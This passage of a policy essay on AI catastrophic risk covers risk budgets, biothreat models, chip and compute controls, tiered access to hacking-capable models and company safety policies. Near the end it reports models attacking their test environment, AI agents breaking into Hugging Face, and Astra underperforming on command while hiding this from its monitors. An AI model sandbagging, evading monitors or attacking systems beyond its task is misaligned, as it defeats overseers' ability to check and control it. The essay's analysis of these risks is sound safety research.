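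| Steps required | Expected successes among weak actors | Expected successes among powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

Removing a step makes the weak actors ten times as dangerous but hardly changes the danger from the powerful ones. Better help with each step has a similar effect. If an AI model doubled the weak actors' chance of success at each of five steps, their expected number of successes would rise 32-fold.

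Weak actors can pose too much risk even when powerful actors are the likeliest culprits. With five steps, the powerful actors in the example cause nearly all the successes, but the weak actors still cause 0.1 successes, a hundred times an allowance of 0.001. A regulator that dealt only with the powerful actors would remain far over budget.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in making a catastrophic pathogen is too hard for weak actors. A new pathogen can cause a global catastrophe only if it spreads by itself, and Montague argues that its designer cannot calculate whether it will, because the spread depends mostly on the hosts and their surroundings. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 25 genes, for example, but its ability to spread without symptoms probably depends more on the roughly 27,000 human genes and on how people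 behave. The designer would therefore have to test for spread, and test again after every change. Montague thinks that this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, that only a well-funded group with harmful intent could do it, and that neither biotechnology nor AI will make it much easier.

He presents this as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, who he says hold that weak actors make up most of the danger. Their model gives that result only when few steps remain. They seem closer to his view on the central point than he suggests, because they also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can achieve.

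If Montague is right, N for engineered pandemics is much smaller than 180,000 and may stay small even if design tools become free. He expects the remaining danger to come from ideological groups like Aum Shinrikyo, which are large enough to pay for the testing and small enough to escape notice. But he hasn't measured the difficulty, only judged it. He also leaves out cases that a risk budget has to cover. A known pathogen doesn't need the same testing, and he counts a leak of a natural one as a matter of laboratory safety. Sotos points to a worldwide pandemic caused by an organism preserved in a laboratory. Montague replies that known diseases are less dangerous because doctors understand them, and his main example is smallpox, which already has vaccines and tests.

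The argument also doesn't apply to other dangerous capabilities. For example, someone who writes an attack on a common piece of software can test it on their own copy as often as they like.

Specialists still disagree about which attackers deserve the most attention. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology. It argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, and that AI could make them available. Nelson has since taken the other side. According to almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the American defence agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, complain that the field concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and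 neglects states and terrorist groups.

Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds that AI's help with planning also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so would-be attackers have no new reason to prefer biology. It warns that automated laboratories could reduce the skill required and that economic upheaval could leave more people disgruntled. The budget's s and f could then rise together.

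### A trial with novices

A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. It split 153 novices into a group with access to mid-2025 models and a group with only the internet, and gave both the same series of biological tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

That is about four people against five, so the trial found no sign that the models helped novices finish the whole series. But the groups were so small that the models could have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points in the internet group's favour to 7 points in the AI group's.

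The trial also tested only novices, using one generation of models. A trained biologist who lacks a particular skill might gain more than a novice who lacks all of them, and no comparable trial has yet tested models from 2026. The novices only had to complete tasks in a laboratory, whereas an attacker would also have to obtain materials in secret, avoid arrest and, if Montague is right, test for spread.

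The success rate without AI is as relevant as the difference AI makes when estimating how many people hold a capability. Even a 6% success rate would mean that 60,000 people in a million succeed. How close those people would be to a catastrophic capability depends on how hard the remaining steps are.

### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, creating extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

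He sees little promise in the first as a general solution. Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible and, in his view, so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing particular technologies is more realistic. He favours delaying dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or at least soon after it.

Changing motives does even less against easy mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. This is compatible with Sotos's formula, in which halving p doubles the median lifetime, because Bostrom asks whether devastation happens at all rather than how soon. We don't know whether a new technology would require one attacker or ten thousand to devastate civilisation, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving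 the residual prevents devastation only if the required number lies between the residual's old size and its new one. A factor of two is 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six.

In Sotos's formula for the time until the first disaster, halving p with 180,000 holders raises the median from 3.9 years to 7.7. The extra years are useful if a defence is being developed. Bostrom also thinks screening can be useful while a technology still requires special equipment and only people in certain laboratories can use it.

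That leaves policing and global governance, which he thinks could together stabilise most vulnerabilities. Policing would have to stop nearly every attempt. If 180,000 people had the capability, one in a million of them made an attempt each year and every attempt that wasn't stopped succeeded, the police would have to stop more than 99.4% of attempts to keep the total risk within 0.1% a year. If all eight billion people had it, the police could miss only one attempt in eight million.

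Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of its economic output. Global governance would also be necessary, because a fatal attack could come from a single country that refused to monitor its citizens. Global governance would also be the main remedy where states themselves have incentives to strike.

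An obvious objection is that these powers could be as dangerous as what they prevent. Bostrom lists many of the dangers, including despots who become impossible to overthrow and a world government that falls to a harmful ideology and never allows an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason in favour of such powers, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is.

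Bostrom argues against waiting for a black ball to appear before building the system, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack. A government could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that even this makes oppression more likely.

### Looking into the urn

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, accepts much of this but thinks Bostrom overlooked two less drastic measures. One is to map which technologies lead to which, as in the "tech trees" of strategy games, and mark the dangerous branches before anyone develops them. Ćirković compares a person with such a map to a car mechanic, who can repair an engine without knowing every part in detail.

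A mechanic, however, works on cars that somebody designed and many people have already repaired. Ćirković acknowledges that the problem is very complex but answers that people have often called things impossible that became routine a few decades later. That justifies trying, but hardly relying on success. Whoever made the map would also face the dilemma of Bostrom's physicist. To help governments and companies avoid a dangerous branch, the mapmaker would have to tell them where it is, and a would-be attacker could use the same information.

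He also says that membership of the apocalyptic residual can change. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of it, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković concludes that opposing totalitarian movements would reduce the residual, and that expanded surveillance and policing, even if well intentioned, could enlarge it.

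Ćirković does not estimate the fraction, and a character in a novel is not evidence of how often this happens. Surveillance could create many new enemies and still reduce the number of successful attacks. If it stopped 90% of attempts, attempts would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit. If it stopped only half, they would only have to double, and half might be optimistic against an attacker who needs only a downloaded model and a home computer. Watching only the people who have access to a dangerous capability would alienate far fewer people, but that is possible only while access is limited.

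## Restricting access to keep the number of holders down

Access to a dangerous capability will spread unless someone limits it, and a fixed risk budget is a reason to do so. If p_min is the lowest risk a holder can reach, a budget of B can support at most B/p_min holders, so one way to stay within the budget is to cap N at B/p_min. With the hypothetical budget of 0.1% a year and a p_min of 0.01%, the cap is ten.

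Better safeguards raise the cap, by 25% a year if p_min falls by 20% a year. Suppose there are five holders today. If their number doubles every year, it exceeds the cap after about a year and a half. If restrictions slow that growth to 40% a year, the number exceeds the cap after about six years, and at 25% or less it never does.

### Chips

Chips are easier to track than algorithms or data because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips are still there. If a company in Singapore bought chips under a valid licence and secretly sent them on to China, its stock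 would no longer match its records.

The chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places, and its built-in software could switch it off in a prohibited country. The software could also let it connect only to approved chips, which would prevent smugglers from combining thousands of chips into one large cluster.

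Chip controls slow down newcomers who want to train a large model from scratch or serve one to many customers. They do little to stop people from running a model they have downloaded, since three H100 chips can run a compressed version of GLM-5.3 Flash. The controls have also not kept advanced hacking ability out of the countries they target. China is the main target of American export controls, and the Chinese company Z.ai still trained GLM-5.3.

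### Training runs

A government can also require developers to report, or get a license for, any training run above a certain number of computing operations. Cloud companies could help enforce this. Pilz and colleagues note that a few of these companies probably own a large fraction of all AI computing power, and suggest that they check their customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity. The researchers expect oversight of the largest users to address the most severe risks "at least for a time", provided that those risks come from the most capable models.

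The time is limited because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the computing needed falls by a factor of g a year, a threshold that starts at T₀ must fall to T₀/g^t after t years to cover the same capability. This table starts from 10^26 operations and uses three published estimates of g.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Threshold after one year | After two years | After three years |
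|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

If the threshold falls sixfold each year, it drops from 10^26 operations to about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. Using H100 chips at half their top speed, a developer needs about 26,000 to complete the original number of operations in 90 days, but only about 720 to complete the lower number. If the original run cost $100 million (an invented figure) and chip performance per dollar also improves by 49% a year, the equivalent run costs about $1.25 million two years later. The regulator then has to oversee every organisation that can spend that much.

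A regulator could leave the threshold at 10^26 operations rather than lower it. The rule would still cover the leading developers, whose training runs keep growing, but it would miss everyone who reaches the leaders' old capabilities with smaller runs. A lower threshold would cover more models that are harmless, because the number of operations used in training doesn't measure what a model has learned.

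Even a threshold that falls on schedule would miss small specialised models such as AlphaFold, and probably many developers that distil a stronger model.

### Served models and the case of GPT-6 Astra

A company that keeps its model's weights private can offer a dangerous capability to some customers and withhold it from others. OpenAI has done this with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

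OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, whatever the company's plans for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough:

- The model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them.
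- Given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach this level. In one expert-led test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a web page let it run commands on the computer.

The released version has much narrower uses. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, it helped with defensive work such as reviewing code but would not create exploits. In OpenAI's tests of prompts designed to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting an answer, at least one would work 59% of the time. This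 calculation does not estimate how often attacks would succeed, because repeated attempts are rarely independent, separate filters also screen the requests, and OpenAI can close the account.

Customers who want more must join Daybreak, a programme for cybersecurity professionals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors what they do and requires them to make legal declarations. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in.

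OpenAI measured how often its earlier GPT-5.6 models carried out requests for advanced hacking. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Daybreak Red, completed 95%, so admission to Red almost entirely determined who could use these models for advanced hacking.

OpenAI initially gave Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities only to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research that it also rates Critical. Selected Daybreak Red customers got it first, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* says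 all approved Red customers will get it within weeks. OpenAI says the model helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), 588 of them previously unknown, but outsiders have barely tested these claims.

OpenAI counts as the only holder as long as its vetting and monitoring work, but an attacker could steal a customer's account. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations, according to Dataconomy (2026), while The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the number of security professionals in Daybreak in the "thousands". Suppose each account has a one in 10,000 chance per year of being stolen. With fifty accounts, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 0.5%, and with 3,000 it is 26%. Security keys make each account harder to steal, as does OpenAI's default rule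 that automated requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved networks.

OpenAI decides how many people to admit, and it has reasons to admit more. Fortune reported that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Wider access would also benefit the public, since defenders need these tools to find flaws before attackers do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. Some security researchers complain that even Daybreak Blue leaves them worse off than attackers, who can use open models with the safeguards removed.

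Tiered access slows misuse through a company's own service. It probably also makes the restricted skills harder to distil, because most customers get few answers they could train a student model on. But it cannot stop another developer from publishing a model with similar abilities, and open models have recently been only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking.

### Publication and theft of weights

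A stolen copy of the weights adds one holder, unless the thief passes it on, while publishing the weights adds an unknown number. Pilz and colleagues want developers of advanced models to give the weights only to responsible researchers, under controlled conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the weights of the most advanced systems from terrorists, as they do with other sensitive information. Developers have started to improve their security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company encrypts saved copies of Astra and isolates the systems it uses to develop the model.

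A ban on publishing dangerous weights would be most useful for a capability that no open model has yet, because it would not remove existing copies. It would also bind only publishers within the government's reach, and Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. If the United States alone banned publication, Americans would lose the benefits of publishing their own models, and the number of holders would still jump as soon as a Chinese developer released comparable weights.

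A regulator would also have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. A ban based on training compute would become less effective over time, as any compute threshold does. Basing the ban on tests of dangerous abilities would avoid that problem, but the tests could miss abilities that appear only after someone fine-tunes the model or connects it to better tools.

### Deterring states and excluding terrorists

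*Superintelligence Strategy* combines these controls with a plan for the states that will have advanced AI anyway. Its main concern is superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would see a rival's attempt to build it as a threat to its own survival, whether or not the rival could control the result. They expect the threatened state to sabotage the project, first with spies and hidden cyberattacks, then with open cyberattacks, and in an extreme case by bombing data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that expects its project to fail this way has less reason to start it.

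Hendrycks and colleagues don't think threats will restrain terrorists and small pariah states, whose behaviour is less predictable. For these actors, the strategy relies on nonproliferation, which means keeping chips and weights away from them and getting AI companies to block malicious use. The result would be a few powerful holders that watch each other, with as few other holders as possible.

Deterrence addresses a problem that a cap on N cannot solve, because even two or three frightened states can be dangerous. It also creates a danger, since a government might mistake sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend agreeing in advance on what counts as escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

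One weakness in the comparison with uranium is that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls severalfold each year, while a bomb still needs several kilograms of fissile material, as it did in 1945. Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for chip controls on a correlation of over 95% between training compute and test performance. The correlation supports limiting compute to hold back the frontier, but such limits don't stop existing capabilities from needing less compute each year. They suggest that AI systems could inspect facilities without revealing secrets, and that this could help "in the far future", when AI development may need less computing. But better algorithms are already reducing the computing needed for any fixed capability.

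### MIRI's proposed agreement

MIRI wants to stop everyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. In budget terms, it considers p_min for superintelligence too high for even one holder. If the safest developer could not get its yearly risk below 10%, its risk alone would be at least 100 times a yearly budget of 0.1%.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what this would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. It would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. The coalition would locate the world's AI chips and allow clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities. Countries that refused to join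 could face export controls, sanctions and, in the end, disruption of their projects.

These limits are strict enough that training DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, would break them. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and used principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Scher and colleagues think the agreement must restrict research on better algorithms because they make training cheaper. The largest cluster that the agreement would leave unmonitored, sixteen H100s, would need about four years at half speed to complete 10^24 operations. If algorithms improve by 3x a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, then after two years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in just over five months. At 6x a year, it would take about six weeks. The owner would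 be breaking the agreement, but inspectors would not be monitoring the chips.

Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, which give less warning than steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. They would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and restrict larger training runs to methods on an approved list. They think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This part of the plan looks the hardest to verify, because an unpublished idea is much easier to hide than a data centre.

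The agreement controls training much more than use. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory and could run GLM-5.3 Flash at full quality with half of that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model capable of causing a catastrophe already exists, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. They wrote this in 2025, before OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so a limit on training may already be too late to address the risk from hacking.

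They also concede that neither government was concerned enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows.

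### Power, fairness and surveillance

Critics of restriction often worry that it concentrates power. If only three companies or two governments have the most capable AI, everyone else depends on their decisions. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave control of it to perhaps one to ten people. This is a good defence of a ban that covers everyone, since nobody would then have the technology, but a weaker defence of a cap that lets a few chosen holders continue. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on rival states to sabotage any bid for a monopoly, which would protect those states from one another but would not protect citizens from their own governments.

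If society counts a seizure of power as a catastrophe, each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe (p) may rise as the number of holders (N) falls. Suppose each of ten holders has a yearly chance of only 0.005% of seizing power, because the other nine could resist. If there were only two holders, the chance for each might be 0.05%. The total risk would then double, from 0.05% to 0.1%, so the smallest number of holders would not be the safest.

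Restriction also favours large companies. Their lawyers and security departments make a licence easier to get, and they may help write the rules. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to stay ahead even without restrictions. Smaller companies can build products on a served model without holding its weights, but their supplier may be a competitor that can raise prices or cut them off. A regulator could reduce the problem by basing admission on demonstrated safety instead of size or seniority, if it had a reliable way to measure safety.

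Poorer countries have a similar complaint. Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would start as the only members of the executive council, and countries outside the agreement could not own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. Countries that joined would keep access to existing AI and could get help with infrastructure. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a comparable bargain, and 191 states have joined it. Scher and colleagues note that it probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea signed and later built weapons. A few extra holders over half a century may be tolerable if the risk budget covers ten, but not if the ban must never fail.

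The more computing power a dangerous model needs, the less surveillance a restriction requires. If it needs thousands of chips, inspectors can watch data centres and leave most people alone, which is far less intrusive than Bostrom's preventive policing. Scher and colleagues add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some research, and that narrow powers and international oversight would reduce abuse. But if a home computer became enough, the restriction would require monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and call it morally undesirable, which is another reason they want early controls on research to stop algorithmic progress.

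A final objection is that controls only delay the spread of a capability. Pilz and colleagues largely agree, and warn that fully controlling that spread may remain "an elusive goal" even with global coordination. A delay still helps if p_min keeps falling in the meantime. If it falls 20% a year, a three-year delay nearly doubles the number of holders the budget can support. If safeguards don't improve, the delay makes society safer for those three years but leaves the same problem afterward.

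### How safe are the remaining holders?

Capping the number of holders gives each remaining holder a larger share of the risk budget, but does not reduce the risk that any of them runs. With an illustrative budget of 0.1%, five careless companies that each run a risk of 0.1% have a combined risk of about 0.5%, five times the budget, while fifty careful companies at 0.001% each use only half of it.

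Having fewer holders does make compliance easier to check. With five holders instead of fifty, each needs about 15,000 trials without a failure to show that it complies, rather than 150,000, and the regulator has only five companies to visit. A cap also reduces the risk of theft and of accidents in training, but it reduces misuse less, because the customers of companies that close would move to the remaining ones.

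OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how much depends on the few companies that already have frontier models. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when only a handful of companies had models that capable, and restricting newcomers would not have prevented it. OpenAI later tested whether its models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement if it holds outside tests that OpenAI designed. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that its monitors read. When told to underperform on a test, Astra could do so without the monitors noticing.

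## Giving up per-actor limits

When there are more holders than a fixed budget can support, society can try to reduce their number, or it can stop requiring each to stay within a share of the total. It could let the total risk grow along with the benefits of wider access. It could keep a limit on each holder but drop the limit on the total. Or it could judge each holder only by the risk it adds to what others already cause, as several AI companies do in their safety policies.

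### A budget that grows with the benefits

Society often accepts more accidents as more people take part in an activity. More drivers cause more road deaths, but they also make more journeys. If every holder of an AI capability uses it to develop medicines, a hundred holders may produce twenty times as much benefit as five, which could justify twenty times as much risk. The amount of risk allowed to each holder would then stay the same however many others joined.

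Someone has to decide how much risk a given benefit justifies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, wrote in June 2025 that this decision needs public debate and suitable institutions, and that developers can help by being open about their thresholds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company makes this judgement itself and explains in regular risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision. A company is not well placed to weigh benefits against risks, because it earns money from the benefits while other people would suffer most of the harm.

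The comparison with driving also assumes that society recovers from each accident. After a car crash everyone else goes on driving, so the benefits continue. Suppose instead that a catastrophe ends the benefits for good. Each holder produces a benefit v per year and runs a small yearly risk p. Together, N holders produce Nv a year, and the average time until the catastrophe is about 1/(Np) years. The expected benefit before the catastrophe is therefore

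Nv × 1/(Np) = v/p,

which does not depend on N. If each holder runs a risk of 0.02% a year, five holders can expect about 1,000 years before a catastrophe and a hundred holders about 50 years. Both groups provide 5,000 holder-years of benefit. Adding holders brings the benefits forward without increasing them, and if newcomers mostly duplicate what earlier holders do, it reduces them. Halving p, by contrast, doubles the expected benefit for any number of holders.

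Earlier benefits can still be very valuable. People who are ill now cannot wait a thousand years for a medicine, and some early benefits, such as better vaccines, might lower p for everyone. Many catastrophes that a budget could cover would also leave most of society intact. A pandemic that killed a million people would be irreversible for the victims but would not end all future benefits, so some growth in the budget might be reasonable. However, the people who die may not be those who benefited, and a budget that grows in proportion to N soon stops being a useful limit. With 5,000 holders at 0.02% each, it would allow an average of one catastrophe a year.

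### A limit for each satellite

American guidelines on space debris set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that a satellite falling back to Earth will injure or kill someone. An operator that brings down one satellite a year at this limit would hurt somebody about once in 10,000 years. But an operator that has 10,000 satellites and replaces each after five years brings down 2,000 a year. If each one just meets the limit, that operator can expect a casualty every five years.

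The true risk could be far lower. Even 2,000 satellites pose almost no danger if they burn up completely on the way down, so the risk from a real constellation depends on how much of each satellite reaches the ground as well as on the number of satellites. But a per-object limit gives an operator no reason to reduce each satellite's risk below 1 in 10,000 as its constellation grows.

Such a limit can reward an operator for splitting up a risk. One heavy satellite with a 1 in 2,000 chance of hurting someone would exceed the limit, but ten lighter ones that did the same job at 1 in 10,000 each would meet it, even though their total risk is twice as high. A limit on each AI model would have a similar weakness if a company could replace one model with ten specialised ones.

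Most AI companies' safety policies also set limits without capping the total risk across companies, because each policy covers only the company that wrote it. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". If fifty companies kept such a promise instead of five, the combined risk could be ten times as high. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve published policies and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Each company applies these conditions to its own models and safeguards.

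A per-actor limit without a total has practical advantages. A regulator can enforce it without counting the holders, and a company's obligations don't change when a rival appears. The regulator can also set the limit low enough to allow for more holders. With the illustrative budget of 0.1% a year, a limit of 0.001% covers up to a hundred holders. The regulator would have to lower the limit only when a hundred-and-first arrived, though it might not notice if it wasn't counting.

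### Comparing a company with its rivals

Marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues use to judge open models, can also serve as a standard for companies. If the baseline for comparison is fixed, such as the models available in 2023, other companies' later releases don't affect how a company's model is judged. If the baseline is whatever competitors currently offer, a rival's carelessness can weaken a company's obligations.

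*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, examined this practice. As of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies, and at least six of these referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the clearest clauses.

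| Company and date of policy | What a rival must have done | What the company undertakes or must find |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | passed a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the American government to regulate it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | confirm this rigorously, announce the change, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
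| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | made a similarly capable model public with weaker security | find that stronger security would bring little benefit |

Anthropic reasoned that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI would weaken its safeguards only if doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Google DeepMind called its security recommendations "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. OpenAI's clause is the most demanding because it requires proof about the rival and requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay at least slightly stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's statement is narrower in one respect, because it concerns protecting model weights from theft.

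All three clauses are additions to earlier policies. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September. Google issued another version in April 2026, and OpenAI began revising its framework in August, so the 2025 wording may not last.

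Under Meta's February 2025 policy, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies each release a model that makes the same attack possible, neither model is critical, because the attack could still occur using the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

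### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic changed its policy the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

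A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post about the rewrite, objected that Anthropic had replaced an unconditional policy with a conditional one, and that it could have stated the condition from the start. This is mostly fair, although the policy had not been fully unconditional since October 2024, when Anthropic added its clause about rivals. That clause was an exception to a general commitment, whereas in version 3.0 whether there is a commitment depends partly on what rivals do.

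The version of July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers of the most advanced models protect their weights against well-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to meet the full set of recommendations alone. It commits itself to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research:

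- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall level of protection.

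These commitments do not cover what may be the most common case, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards or safeguards that Anthropic cannot assess. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A clear lead is unlikely when the gaps are that small, and strong evidence about every rival is hard to get.

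Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so. If it relies on marginal risk, going ahead partly because others pose similar dangers, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. These rules make the reasoning easier to criticise, but they do not limit the risk.

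*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic considers the threshold met if, for example, it observes or expects AI progress at double the previous fastest sustained rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. A day before the filing, it had said that it did not think its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. The distinction between the company's overall progress and a particular model matters for the commitments to delay, because they depend on a highly capable model that exists or is imminent.

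### Does one company's restraint lower the total?

Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on many developers. If the careful ones pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on advanced models and to influence policy. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Companies may also fear that costly safeguards will put them at a disadvantage, although Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

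An invented example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose five companies have equal numbers of customers, and the only risk is misuse by those customers. One careful company runs a risk of 0.01% a year and each of the other four runs 0.1%, for a total of 0.41%. If only the careful company pauses, and all its customers spread evenly among the others, the total rises to 0.5%.

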